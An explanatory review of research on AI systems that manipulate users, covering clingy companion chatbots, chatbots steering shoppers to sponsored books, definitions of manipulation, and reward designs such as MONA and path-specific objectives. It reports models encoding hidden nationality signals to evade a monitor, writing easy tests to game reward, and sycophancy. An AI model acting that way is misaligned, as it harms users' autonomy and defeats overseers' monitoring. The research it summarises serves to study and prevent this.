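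De Freitas and colleagues attribute the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In their analysis, anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Curiosity helped explain the effect of promising "one more thing". As in other attempts to separate the causes of an effect, the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings. A follow-up with 1,160 people provides better evidence. The promise raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

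That rules out greater enjoyment as the reason people stayed, and curiosity may not be the main reason either. In the follow-up, curiosity statistically accounted for only 6 or 7 extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages, which is less than a tenth of the total effect if that effect was as large as in the first experiment. Many people may have stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In these, 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% tried to turn the chatbot down gently.

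The promise also works partly by leading the user to believe there is something worth hearing. Someone who stays to hear a useful reminder has responded to accurate information, but if the character has nothing to add, it has misled them.

The audit can't establish how the apps came to produce these replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. A company might have trained or selected its model for longer conversations, written instructions for a clingy character, or done neither, since a model that imitates human writing will have been trained on many stories in which lovers beg each other to stay. The companies had a financial reason to keep people talking, and Flourish's results show that such replies are avoidable. But on three of the apps the researchers tested popular characters, so users' choices may have favored the clingy ones. Optimization also doesn't always make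 a chatbot clingy, since the Love-trained model ended conversations too soon.

### Choosing a book with a shopping assistant

As well as talking, an AI agent can search a shop, put items in a basket and fill in forms for a user. This gives it new ways to influence the result, including the order in which it lists options. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the effects of ordering and words. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books it showed, and promoted those books in different ways.

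| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Placing the sponsored book first made little difference, while persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose one. An optimizer with these options would settle on persuasion, a clear counterexample to the idea that a search for whatever works will favor other methods. In other experiments, chatbots also got people to sign petitions and donate. But this chatbot showed only about five books at a time, so people could easily look at them all. Order would probably matter more in a long list, as it did for hotels.

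The chatbots told to persuade did much of it without arguing for the sponsored books. They wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about others, and often described the alternatives flatly or added warnings about them. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot played down the alternatives more, though this is only a correlation because the chatbots picked their own tactics. A flat description makes a book easier to overlook without giving the reader a reason to reject it.

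The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, and only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. At the end, participants could trade their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but that conclusion is too strong because a group of 400 people is too small to reliably reveal a drop of five points. When participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups, although most of those who had chosen to keep it did not change their minds.

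How a chatbot presents itself can also matter. In Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), *Whale You Go Green*, 576 Americans chose between pairs of products on a screen, and most talked with a chatbot about sustainability partway through. All the chatbots had the same facts about packaging. Participants who spoke with an animated character, such as a beluga whale, then chose more sustainable products than those who typed to a plain chatbot. Only the whale significantly improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. This looks like behavior changing without a matching change in belief, but participants may have heard different facts, because the chatbots shared most facts only when asked. Participants didn't buy the products, so their choices cost them nothing.

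Changing how people feel about a chatbot doesn't always change what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots that differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. The differences affected people's mood and trust, but the chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on donations. People who spoke with pessimistic chatbots trusted them less and felt worse, yet tended to give more.

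### When the agent does the work

These experiments tested what chatbots say and how they say it, and in each one the person still made the choice. An agent that handles the whole task has other ways to affect the outcome, and the closest evidence on those comes from older products.

| Lever | What a shopping agent could do | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled choices | Add insurance to an order unless the user removes it | Netflix viewers watched less with autoplay off |
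| Timing of interruptions | Ask for approval when the user is too busy to check | Notification systems raised visits by changing when they sent messages |
| Effort | Renew a subscription itself, but send the user to a website to cancel | Obstructing refusal raised sign-ups for a data protection plan |
| Questions | Ask about comfort and never about price | A simulation without human participants |

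*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulation to examine how a shopping agent could steer a purchase by choosing what to ask. An agent that asks a shoe buyer only about comfort says nothing false, but it will probably recommend more expensive shoes than one that also asks about budget. The simulation can show that this is possible in principle, but not how real shoppers would respond. Many would presumably mention their budget anyway.

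Effort may affect choices more with agents than with websites. People use an agent because they don't want to do the work themselves, so an option the agent won't handle may feel like much more work than it used to. In the earlier model of viewers deciding whether to continue a series, half continued when both options were equally easy. If the same 100 people were deciding whether to keep a subscription, and the agent renewed it automatically but left them to spend 40 seconds canceling it, 90 would keep it.

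AI agents could also counter these effects. An agent that cancels unwanted subscriptions on request would remove the obstacles that companies such as Amazon have put in their customers' way, and one that compares every hotel in a city would make the order of the list matter less. Whether agents help in this way depends largely on what their developers reward. A developer who rewards an agent for every approved purchase would also reward it when someone in a meeting taps "approve" just to make the message go away.

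## What counts as manipulation when nothing false is said

An agent can ask for approval while its user is in a meeting, and a video app can start the next episode automatically, without either making a false statement. Many people would still call these designs manipulative. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that even in cases involving only two people.

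The main definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. Suppose a team kept each of these five designs because it raised an outcome metric in an A/B test. None contains a false statement.

1. An app tells a user at nine in the evening that a friend has posted a video, because nine is when this user is most likely to come back.
2. The next episode of a series starts five seconds after the last one ends.
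3. A subscription service puts its cancel button four pages deep.
4. A companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already? We've only talked for five minutes."
5. A fundraising chatbot mentions one true fact about a charity. The team picked it from a long list only because it brought in the most donations.

We assume for now that the team understood how each design works. Having an algorithm make the choice instead raises a separate problem.

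### Five definitions and their weak points

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026).

The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that some of it is done openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She may see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it. This view puts part of the blame on people who fail to notice, and it suggests educating the public instead of restraining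 the manipulator. Defenders can reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has merely acted on a bad reason, but that would mean the father hasn't manipulated his daughter, which is hard to accept.

Another group of definitions describes manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this means changing what someone does without any input from their deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Hardly anything meets that standard, and the guilt trip doesn't, since the daughter did think about whether to go. A looser reading includes any influence that works through something other than reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is far too broad, since it covers graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for a job interview.

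Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives a more detailed definition. People have three "levers", belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the choice at hand.
- Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

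To manipulate someone is to try to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator himself considers ideal. A person can do this while saying only true things. Noggle describes a couple who take turns choosing a restaurant. When it is her turn, he sulks. She already knew what he wanted, so his sulking doesn't change her beliefs about that. He is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than he knows she should.

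Noggle's definition depends on what the influencer believes, so an advertiser who sincerely thinks that a car will make its buyer young again manipulates nobody, however misleading the commercial is. Noggle accepts this and compares it to lying, since someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar. The analogy is fair, but the definition gives companies a reason not to find out how their designs work. Nagging is also a problem for the definition, because a parent who buys a phone to end a child's nagging may have judged the situation well.

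Nagging counts as manipulation if manipulation is defined as pressure, where the influencer makes refusing unpleasant, but not enough to amount to coercion. In a standard example, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. But this definition leaves out Shakespeare's Iago, whom nearly everyone regards as a manipulator, because he gets his way by planting suspicions instead of making threats. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as one kind of manipulation among several.

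Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for it. By this definition, Klenk argues, a meditation app's notifications are manipulative if the designers would have sent them whether or not the messages showed users a reason to meditate.

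Klenk concedes that much ordinary selling then counts as manipulation, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This keeps the definition consistent but makes it less useful, because we need a second theory to identify which careless influence people should object to.

### The verdicts

The table applies the five definitions to the five cases, using the looser reading of bypassing reason.

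| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder at nine | Depends | Depends | No | No | Yes |
| Autoplay | No | Yes | Depends | Barely | Yes |
| Buried cancel button | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guilt-laden goodbye | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True fact picked for its effect | Depends | No | Depends | No | Yes |

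The definitions come closest to agreeing on the case where a chatbot answers a user's goodbye by trying to keep them talking. Only the hidden-influence definition doesn't count this as manipulation, because the user can see what the reply is meant to do.

The cancel button is almost the reverse. Members notice the nuisance and respond to it, so the button's influence isn't hidden even though the button is hard to find. The design also doesn't touch any of Noggle's levers. In a footnote, Noggle sets aside cases in which someone alters another person's circumstances, and compares this to herding cattle, whereas operating the levers is like riding a horse. Friction falls on the herding side of that comparison.

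The line between changing a situation and changing a mind isn't always clear. When Iago drops a handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicions, he changes only the scene, but this affects Othello's mind as directly as a lie would. Autoplay changes what happens when viewers do nothing, which sounds like herding, but Noggle counts tempting people as manipulation. By that standard, autoplay is manipulative if the team expects it to keep viewers watching when they think they should be asleep.

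If manipulation means hidden influence, whether the reminder and the true fact are manipulative depends on what has to be hidden. The user sees the reminder but not why it came at nine, and the donor sees the fact but not the list it came from. If manipulation means bypassing reason, whether the reminder is manipulative depends on why nine works. The user may be free to enjoy the video at that hour, or just too tired to resist it. The true fact is manipulative by Noggle's definition if the team knowingly left out something the donor needed, such as how much of the money goes on salaries.

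The carelessness criterion gives the same result in every row because it depends on how the team made its choices. An A/B test on an outcome metric compares effects on behavior and records nothing about reasons, so a team that keeps a design on that basis alone has chosen it carelessly. The team could avoid carelessness in choosing the fundraising fact by first discarding every fact it thought irrelevant to the decision and then testing the rest. That would be an improvement even if donors heard the same sentence, because without this filter the team would use an irrelevant fact as soon as one performed better.

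### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use, and the trouble with each, but they don't settle on a definition.

A system's incentives depend on how it can raise its reward. In the goodbye example, the reply makes the person feel guilty, the guilt prolongs the conversation, and the longer conversation raises the reward. Manipulation doesn't strictly require an incentive, because an untrained system choosing at random could in principle produce the same guilt-laden reply.

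Intent separates accidents from reliable behavior. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behavior if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves some objective. They add that this definition leaves open whether the system has a mind, and that designers stay responsible for what it does.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't accept it has been coerced. The claim about coercion seems wrong when a user who is saying goodbye recognizes the guilt trip, resents it and stays another minute anyway. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them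 to say yes.

Under one definition of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. The difficulty is deciding what "without it" means. Suppose an evening with a ranked feed is worth 5 to a user, one with a chronological feed 6, and one with no feed 4. The ranking harms this user compared with the chronological feed and benefits them compared with no feed. Neither baseline is obviously right, and the numbers would depend on contested judgments about what makes an evening go well.

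### When the optimizer has no idea of guilt

Intent is the hardest of these to apply to a simple optimizer. A bandit might choose between two replies to a goodbye, a neutral one and "You're leaving already?", and store only the average time people stay after each. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longer after the question, so the bandit would come to choose it more often. Even if the question works by making people feel guilty, the bandit stores no information about guilt.

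Carroll and colleagues cite a definition, modeled on criminal law, with four conditions for intending a result. The bandit meets them all for the longer conversation:

| Condition | The longer conversation | The user's guilt |
|---|---|---|
| The system had alternatives | Yes, the neutral goodbye | Yes |
| It can observe the result | Yes, it records seconds | No |
| It foresees that the action causes the result | Yes, in its stored averages | No |
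| The result benefits it | Yes, seconds are its reward | Only through the seconds |

So the bandit intends the extra time but not the guilt that produces it, even though its behavior depends on that guilt. If users stopped feeling guilty, they would leave sooner, the average would fall, and the bandit would go back to the neutral goodbye. The software contains only two averages and a rule for picking the larger, with no plan to make people feel bad. Carroll and colleagues warn that, similarly, a more complex system's planning may influence a mind without looking like a plan to do so.

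Noggle's definition can't apply to the bandit, which has no view about what users ought to feel. Carelessness applies more easily, if a system can "disregard" reasons simply by not representing them. Klenk suspects that most machines can't aim to reveal reasons because they don't grasp what a reason is. That is plainly true of a bandit, but less convincing for a language model that can explain why an argument is bad. Still, a model that recognizes good reasons may have learned to offer whatever is rewarded.

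The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers philosophers have suggested to the question of whether software can manipulate people if it has no intentions. Manipulation might not require intent, or software might be capable only of something "manipulation-like". Or a system might count as manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. For manipulation between people, Marcia Baron has argued that it can be enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

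For a product that already exists, looking to the designers seems the most useful approach. They chose the metric and put the guilt-laden reply on the list, and they can read the results. Their responsibility is less clear when an agent writes its own replies and produces a line that nobody had thought of. The designers may have taken every precaution anyone could expect, and the user has still suffered a guilt trip. Once the line turns up in the logs, however, the designers can choose whether to keep it.

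### Definitions in use

Companies and lawmakers need a working definition of manipulation before philosophers agree on one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition Google DeepMind used to test its Gemini 3 Pro model. In the paper, "persuasion" covers any influence aimed at changing a belief or behavior. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these stand up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

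They treat manipulation as related to but distinct from coercion, which restricts people's options by force, and nudging, which changes how a choice is laid out. Most friction and defaults therefore fall outside the definition. A chatbot's guilt-laden goodbye is a clear candidate for manipulation, but a buried cancel button isn't, even if it keeps far more people paying. The boundary is slightly blurry, since a default that works because people are slow to change things also exploits a bias. The word "deliberately" also brings back the problem of the bandit, although in practice the researchers count manipulative cues in a model's messages, which doesn't require knowing the model's intent.

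This boundary makes sense for a study of conversations, where the model can only send text, but it would be too narrow for an agent that also fills in forms and renews subscriptions. A developer could truthfully report that such an agent rarely manipulates people in this sense, even if it steers them mostly through pre-filled choices.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a system tries to manipulate someone, because the attempt fails to respect that person's ability to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The ban in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act depends on outcomes. As they describe it, the ban covers AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit vulnerabilities only if these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm".

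The law sets a threshold of significant harm because, without one, a ban on exploiting people's weaknesses could cover a supermarket app that shows chocolate to someone who is hungry. But outcome optimizers tend to produce small effects on very many people. If a design costs each of two million users $10, they lose $20 million in total, though perhaps none of them suffers significant harm. Whether the design breaks the law would then depend on whether a court may add the losses together.

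A harm threshold is also hard to test before release, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured smaller changes in belief and behavior, and how often the model used manipulative cues. Such a test would immediately detect a guilt-laden goodbye. Under Article 5, the same goodbye might matter only if it was likely to cause significant harm, such as keeping a lonely and vulnerable person from sleep night after night.

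Other developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, also refer to manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models, but standards for evaluating it are still at an early stage. People may not need to agree on what to call manipulation. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, identifying the specific feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether it is wrong often matters more. For the cancel button, that feature is wasted effort, which regulators can object to without deciding whether the button manipulates anyone.

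### Would it still work if the person knew?

An agent needs a rule for judging its own next action. One candidate is to ask whether an influence would still work if the person knew how it works and how the agent chose it. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggested something close to this in 2005, arguing that a chain of events is manipulative if it changes someone's behavior "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

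The rule is good at sorting true statements. Suppose half of all hotels are good, and that 80% of guests praise a good hotel while 20% praise a bad one. A shopping agent quotes one real, favorable review. If it picked the review at random, the chance that the hotel is good rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 80\%.$$

But if the agent searched until it found praise, which it could do for any hotel, the quote is no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. A traveler who learns how the agent chose the review should ignore it, so the influence fails the test even though every word of the review is genuine. By contrast, if the agent tells a traveler who wants to swim that the hotel has a pool, the traveler still has that reason to book after learning why the agent mentioned it.

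Some influences still work after they are disclosed, and still seem wrong. Members who know why the cancel button is four pages deep, for example, still have to click through four pages. Klenk describes a marketing professional who doesn't plan to have children but sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She understands how the targeting works and tries to ignore the ads, but she begins to doubt her decision. She didn't want an advertiser to keep raising the question, even if it was a real one and the ads only reminded her of it.

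In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about five sixths of the persuasive chatbot's advantage over neutral descriptions remained when shoppers saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels. But the labels only told people which books were sponsored. A fair test would also have to tell them that the chatbot might be disparaging the others.

Some harmless influences also work less well when the person knows about them. A tutor may start a nervous student on a problem the student is sure to solve. Solving it would do less for the student's confidence if they knew the tutor had picked it for being easy. Magicians and novelists depend on their audiences not noticing every technique, and the audiences are happy with this.

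Both kinds of counterexample suggest also asking whether people approve of the influence. The student would probably thank the tutor, but the marketing professional and the subscribers would not thank anyone. Carroll and colleagues similarly propose that recommender systems ask people how much time they want to spend on a platform and, later, whether they approve of how it has changed them. They mention someone who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. That person has consented to being influenced, and a system that refused to influence them would be useless to them.

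Approval can't replace the first question, though, because a system that changes what people want may also change what they approve of. Some users defended GPT-4o as a companion after hearing how it flattered people. Disapproval doesn't prove manipulation either. A patient may spend years resenting a doctor's accurate warning about drinking, even though the warning gave them a good reason to drink less.

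For an agent, the two questions together would rule out the selected hotel review and the reminder that works only because its user is too tired to think, but would allow the tutor's easy problem. Friction needs a separate rule, because if an agent renews a subscription by itself but leaves the canceling to its user, an honest explanation doesn't make canceling any easier. The simplest rule is that an agent should undo something as readily as it did it.

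## Designing rewards that do not pay for unwanted influence

A developer can forbid an agent to exploit tired users and still train it on a reward that rises whenever it exploits them. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this conflict, but most protect people's beliefs or preferences. They do little about features such as autoplay, which can change behavior without changing either.

### How changing a person raises the reward

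Let $z_t$ be a person's state at step $t$, including their beliefs, tastes and mood, and let $r(a_t, z_t)$ be the reward when the system takes action $a_t$. Over $H$ steps the system earns

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(a_t, z_t), \qquad \text{where } z_{t+1} \text{ depends on } z_t \text{ and } a_t.$$

An action can raise this sum by getting a better response now or by changing the person so that they respond better later. The number of steps, $H$, is the planning horizon. A longer horizon leaves more time for a change in the person to raise the sum.

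Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over $H$ steps, converting him yields a total reward of $100(H-2)$. If leaving him alone yields 0, the system gets more reward by converting him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple models in which a person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, causing the change always yields more total reward when the horizon is long enough.

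### A diagram with three nodes

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyzes such situations with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward, and others for whatever lies between them. A small diagram of a recommender has three nodes: posts, opinions and clicks. One arrow runs from posts directly to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from posts to the user's opinions, and a third from opinions to clicks.

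A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable, separately from anything else the decision affects, would change its expected reward. In symbols, the incentive exists for a variable $X$ if, under every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where $U$ is the reward and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when only $X$ responds to a decision $d$. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The path from posts through opinions to clicks meets that condition, so a recommender that maximizes clicks may have a reason to change opinions. The diagram can't show how strong the reason is, and it's only as good as the arrows someone has drawn.

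They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so the system gets no reward for changing the user's mind. These predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

In the first section's example of four changes to an app, only the honest message works by changing users' opinion of the app. Autoplay raises return visits through effort or habit, so a reward that excludes effects through opinions would still reward autoplay.

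### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to count only the next reward, so that the system picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[r(a, z_t)].$$

Training a system this way does not reward it for converting Bob. But some influence raises reward immediately and lowers it later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but makes people trust the feed less later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Suppose a clickbait headline gives a reward of 4 now but disappoints the user, so the reward is 1 at every later step, while honest headlines give a reward of 2 at every step.

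| Steps counted | Gain from converting Bob | Gain from clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | +100 | 0 |
| 4 | +200 | −1 |

At every horizon in the table, at least one of the two kinds of influence still increases reward. A short horizon also doesn't prevent the four changes, because a next-day visit already counts as a single reward, so the system selects autoplay without any planning.

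### Penalizing changes in preferences

Another approach allows long horizons but makes it costly to change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item the user picks as another list $x_t$, so that $x_t^\top u_t$ measures how much the item appeals to them. Their recommender maximizes the expected sum over time of

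$$x_t^\top u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}.$$

Here $u_0$ is what the user wanted at the start, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is what they would want by now if they had seen random recommendations, and the designer chooses the two weights $\nu$. The recommended items therefore have to appeal to the user's current preferences, their original ones, and the ones they would have developed without targeting. A system that turned someone into a fan of angry politics would lose reward on the last two terms.

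They tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted toward whatever they expected the feed to satisfy.

| Training | Appeal to current preferences | Appeal to starting preferences | Appeal to preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

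Without the penalty, the long-horizon system ended up showing people feeds that their original selves would have gained nothing from. The penalty fixed this, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would agree.

Because the researchers built the simulation to make a long-horizon system shift preferences, the results don't show how often real systems do. A real company would also have to estimate preferences from clicks. When the researchers did that with the simulated users, the penalized system still scored higher than the unpenalized one. But the unpenalized system's estimated total score was 8.91, while its true score was 6.33, so the estimates understated the problem.

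The choice of baseline is also debatable. A random feed influences people too, and a person who learns mathematics from a recommender has moved away from both baselines, so the penalty would apply even though the change is good.

This penalty, meant to prevent manipulation, works even less well on the four changes. If the team subtracts the part of each effect that ran through belief, the honest message's score falls from 0.4 points to 0. The other three scores stay the same, and autoplay still scores highest at 2.0. In the policy-gradient version, the first push against the message grows from −0.21 to −0.28. The penalty therefore makes the search less likely to choose the message, which is the only change that gives users a reason.

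### No credit for effects through a protected variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalize changes in people but stop rewarding them. They call part of the world delicate if it's hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are one of their examples. If $Z$ is the delicate part, the system chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

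$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z(\bar a))\,\big],$$

which is the reward it would get if it took action $a$ but $Z$ developed as it would have under some default action $\bar a$.

In one illustration, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route, because the objective stops it from moving the person to get the reward but lets it respond to where the person is.

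They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive to influence people protects them only if accidental influence is harmless.

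The formula has the same form as $Y(1, M(0))$, the unobservable quantity that the first section used to separate the effect through belief from the rest of the effect. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects over more than one step, experiments can't identify this quantity without further assumptions, so they compute it in simulation.

Because the formulas match, protecting belief leaves a reward made up of everything except the belief channel, so training pushes the system to find the highest-scoring influence other than persuasion. Of the four changes, the message again scores 0 and autoplay scores 2.0. Protecting mood as well would remove the credit for the upsetting item, but autoplay would still score highest, because the method protects only the variables the designer has named.

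### Approving actions before seeing their results

The remedies so far still use people's responses as the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead have an overseer judge each action in advance. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system looks only one step ahead, so any long-term plan has to make sense to the overseer.

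In one test, a language model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more skeptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

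In another experiment, a model wrote its own tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on tests it hadn't seen.

The method fails when approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of running a fixed copy of the decision model on the rewritten application, and the hidden signals came back. A company could easily make the same mistake if the people who approve designs also watch the daily usage figures, because their approval may come to follow those figures with a delay.

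MONA also can't prevent bad behavior that earns a reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since one flattering reply can earn a high rating by itself. A guilt-laden goodbye might do the same if the overseer finds it charming. The system still has an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. Because the method gives up strategies that overseers don't understand, the researchers didn't recommend it for early 2025 systems.

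Approval would at least let a reviewer reject the upsetting item among the four changes without knowing how many visits it brings. A reviewer is less certain to reject autoplay, because they could sincerely see it as a convenience.

### Why no objective is neutral

All these methods need someone to decide which version of a person should judge the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible answers, using small examples like Bob's. In another, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life.

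| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| The person at the start | The system makes Derek a poet and keeps him miserable |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve, and still makes Derek a poet |
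| Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing |

The other three answers each have a problem. Looking only one step ahead still allows clickbait. Forbidding any change from the person's natural path often forbids nearly everything. Declaring one set of preferences correct requires the designer to know which preferences are correct.

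The mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe both. If the example involved piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, rather than conspiracy theories, many parents would want the system to influence the child. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either make the system so cautious that it does little or make contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable. Their examples show that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another without having solved this problem.

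### Counting the visits people endorse

Behavior is endorsed if the person approves of it on later reflection. A team could ask users the next day whether they were glad they had come back, and count only the visits users endorsed. For each of the four changes, the table below adds invented figures for endorsed visits.

| Change | Extra visits (points) | After removing the belief channel | Extra visits endorsed | Endorsed minus unendorsed |
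|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest message | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Well-timed notification | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Autoplay | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Upsetting item | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

When the system is rewarded for visits that people endorse, it selects the notification. This is the first reward under which autoplay does not rank highest, because the reward depends on whether people approve of the result rather than on which channel produced it.

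But 0.9 of the notification's 1.5 points are visits that people didn't endorse, and the reward doesn't count them. If the reward instead subtracted as much for each unendorsed visit as it adds for an endorsed one, the honest message would score higher, as the last column shows. The two changes tie when it subtracts three eighths as much. The team would have to choose the size of this penalty, which depends on whether "unendorsed" means that people regretted the visit or just didn't care about it.

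Few people answer surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the short-video company Kuaishou attaches a question to about 0.5% of video views, and that people click on fewer than 2% of those questions. At those rates, ten million views would produce fewer than 1,000 answers. A satisfaction rate based on 1,000 answers can have a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is much larger than the differences between the four changes.

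The question's timing matters too. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is playing, once the person has watched seven seconds or half of it. Li and colleagues chose this timing to capture the immediate experience. Someone could truthfully answer yes to forty videos in a row and still regret staying up until two in the morning to watch them.

Li and colleagues checked the answers against behavior and found that people who said they were satisfied also interacted with the video more than they usually did. This suggests people don't answer at random. But a survey is most useful where it disagrees with behavior, and this check can't show whether the answers are right in those cases.

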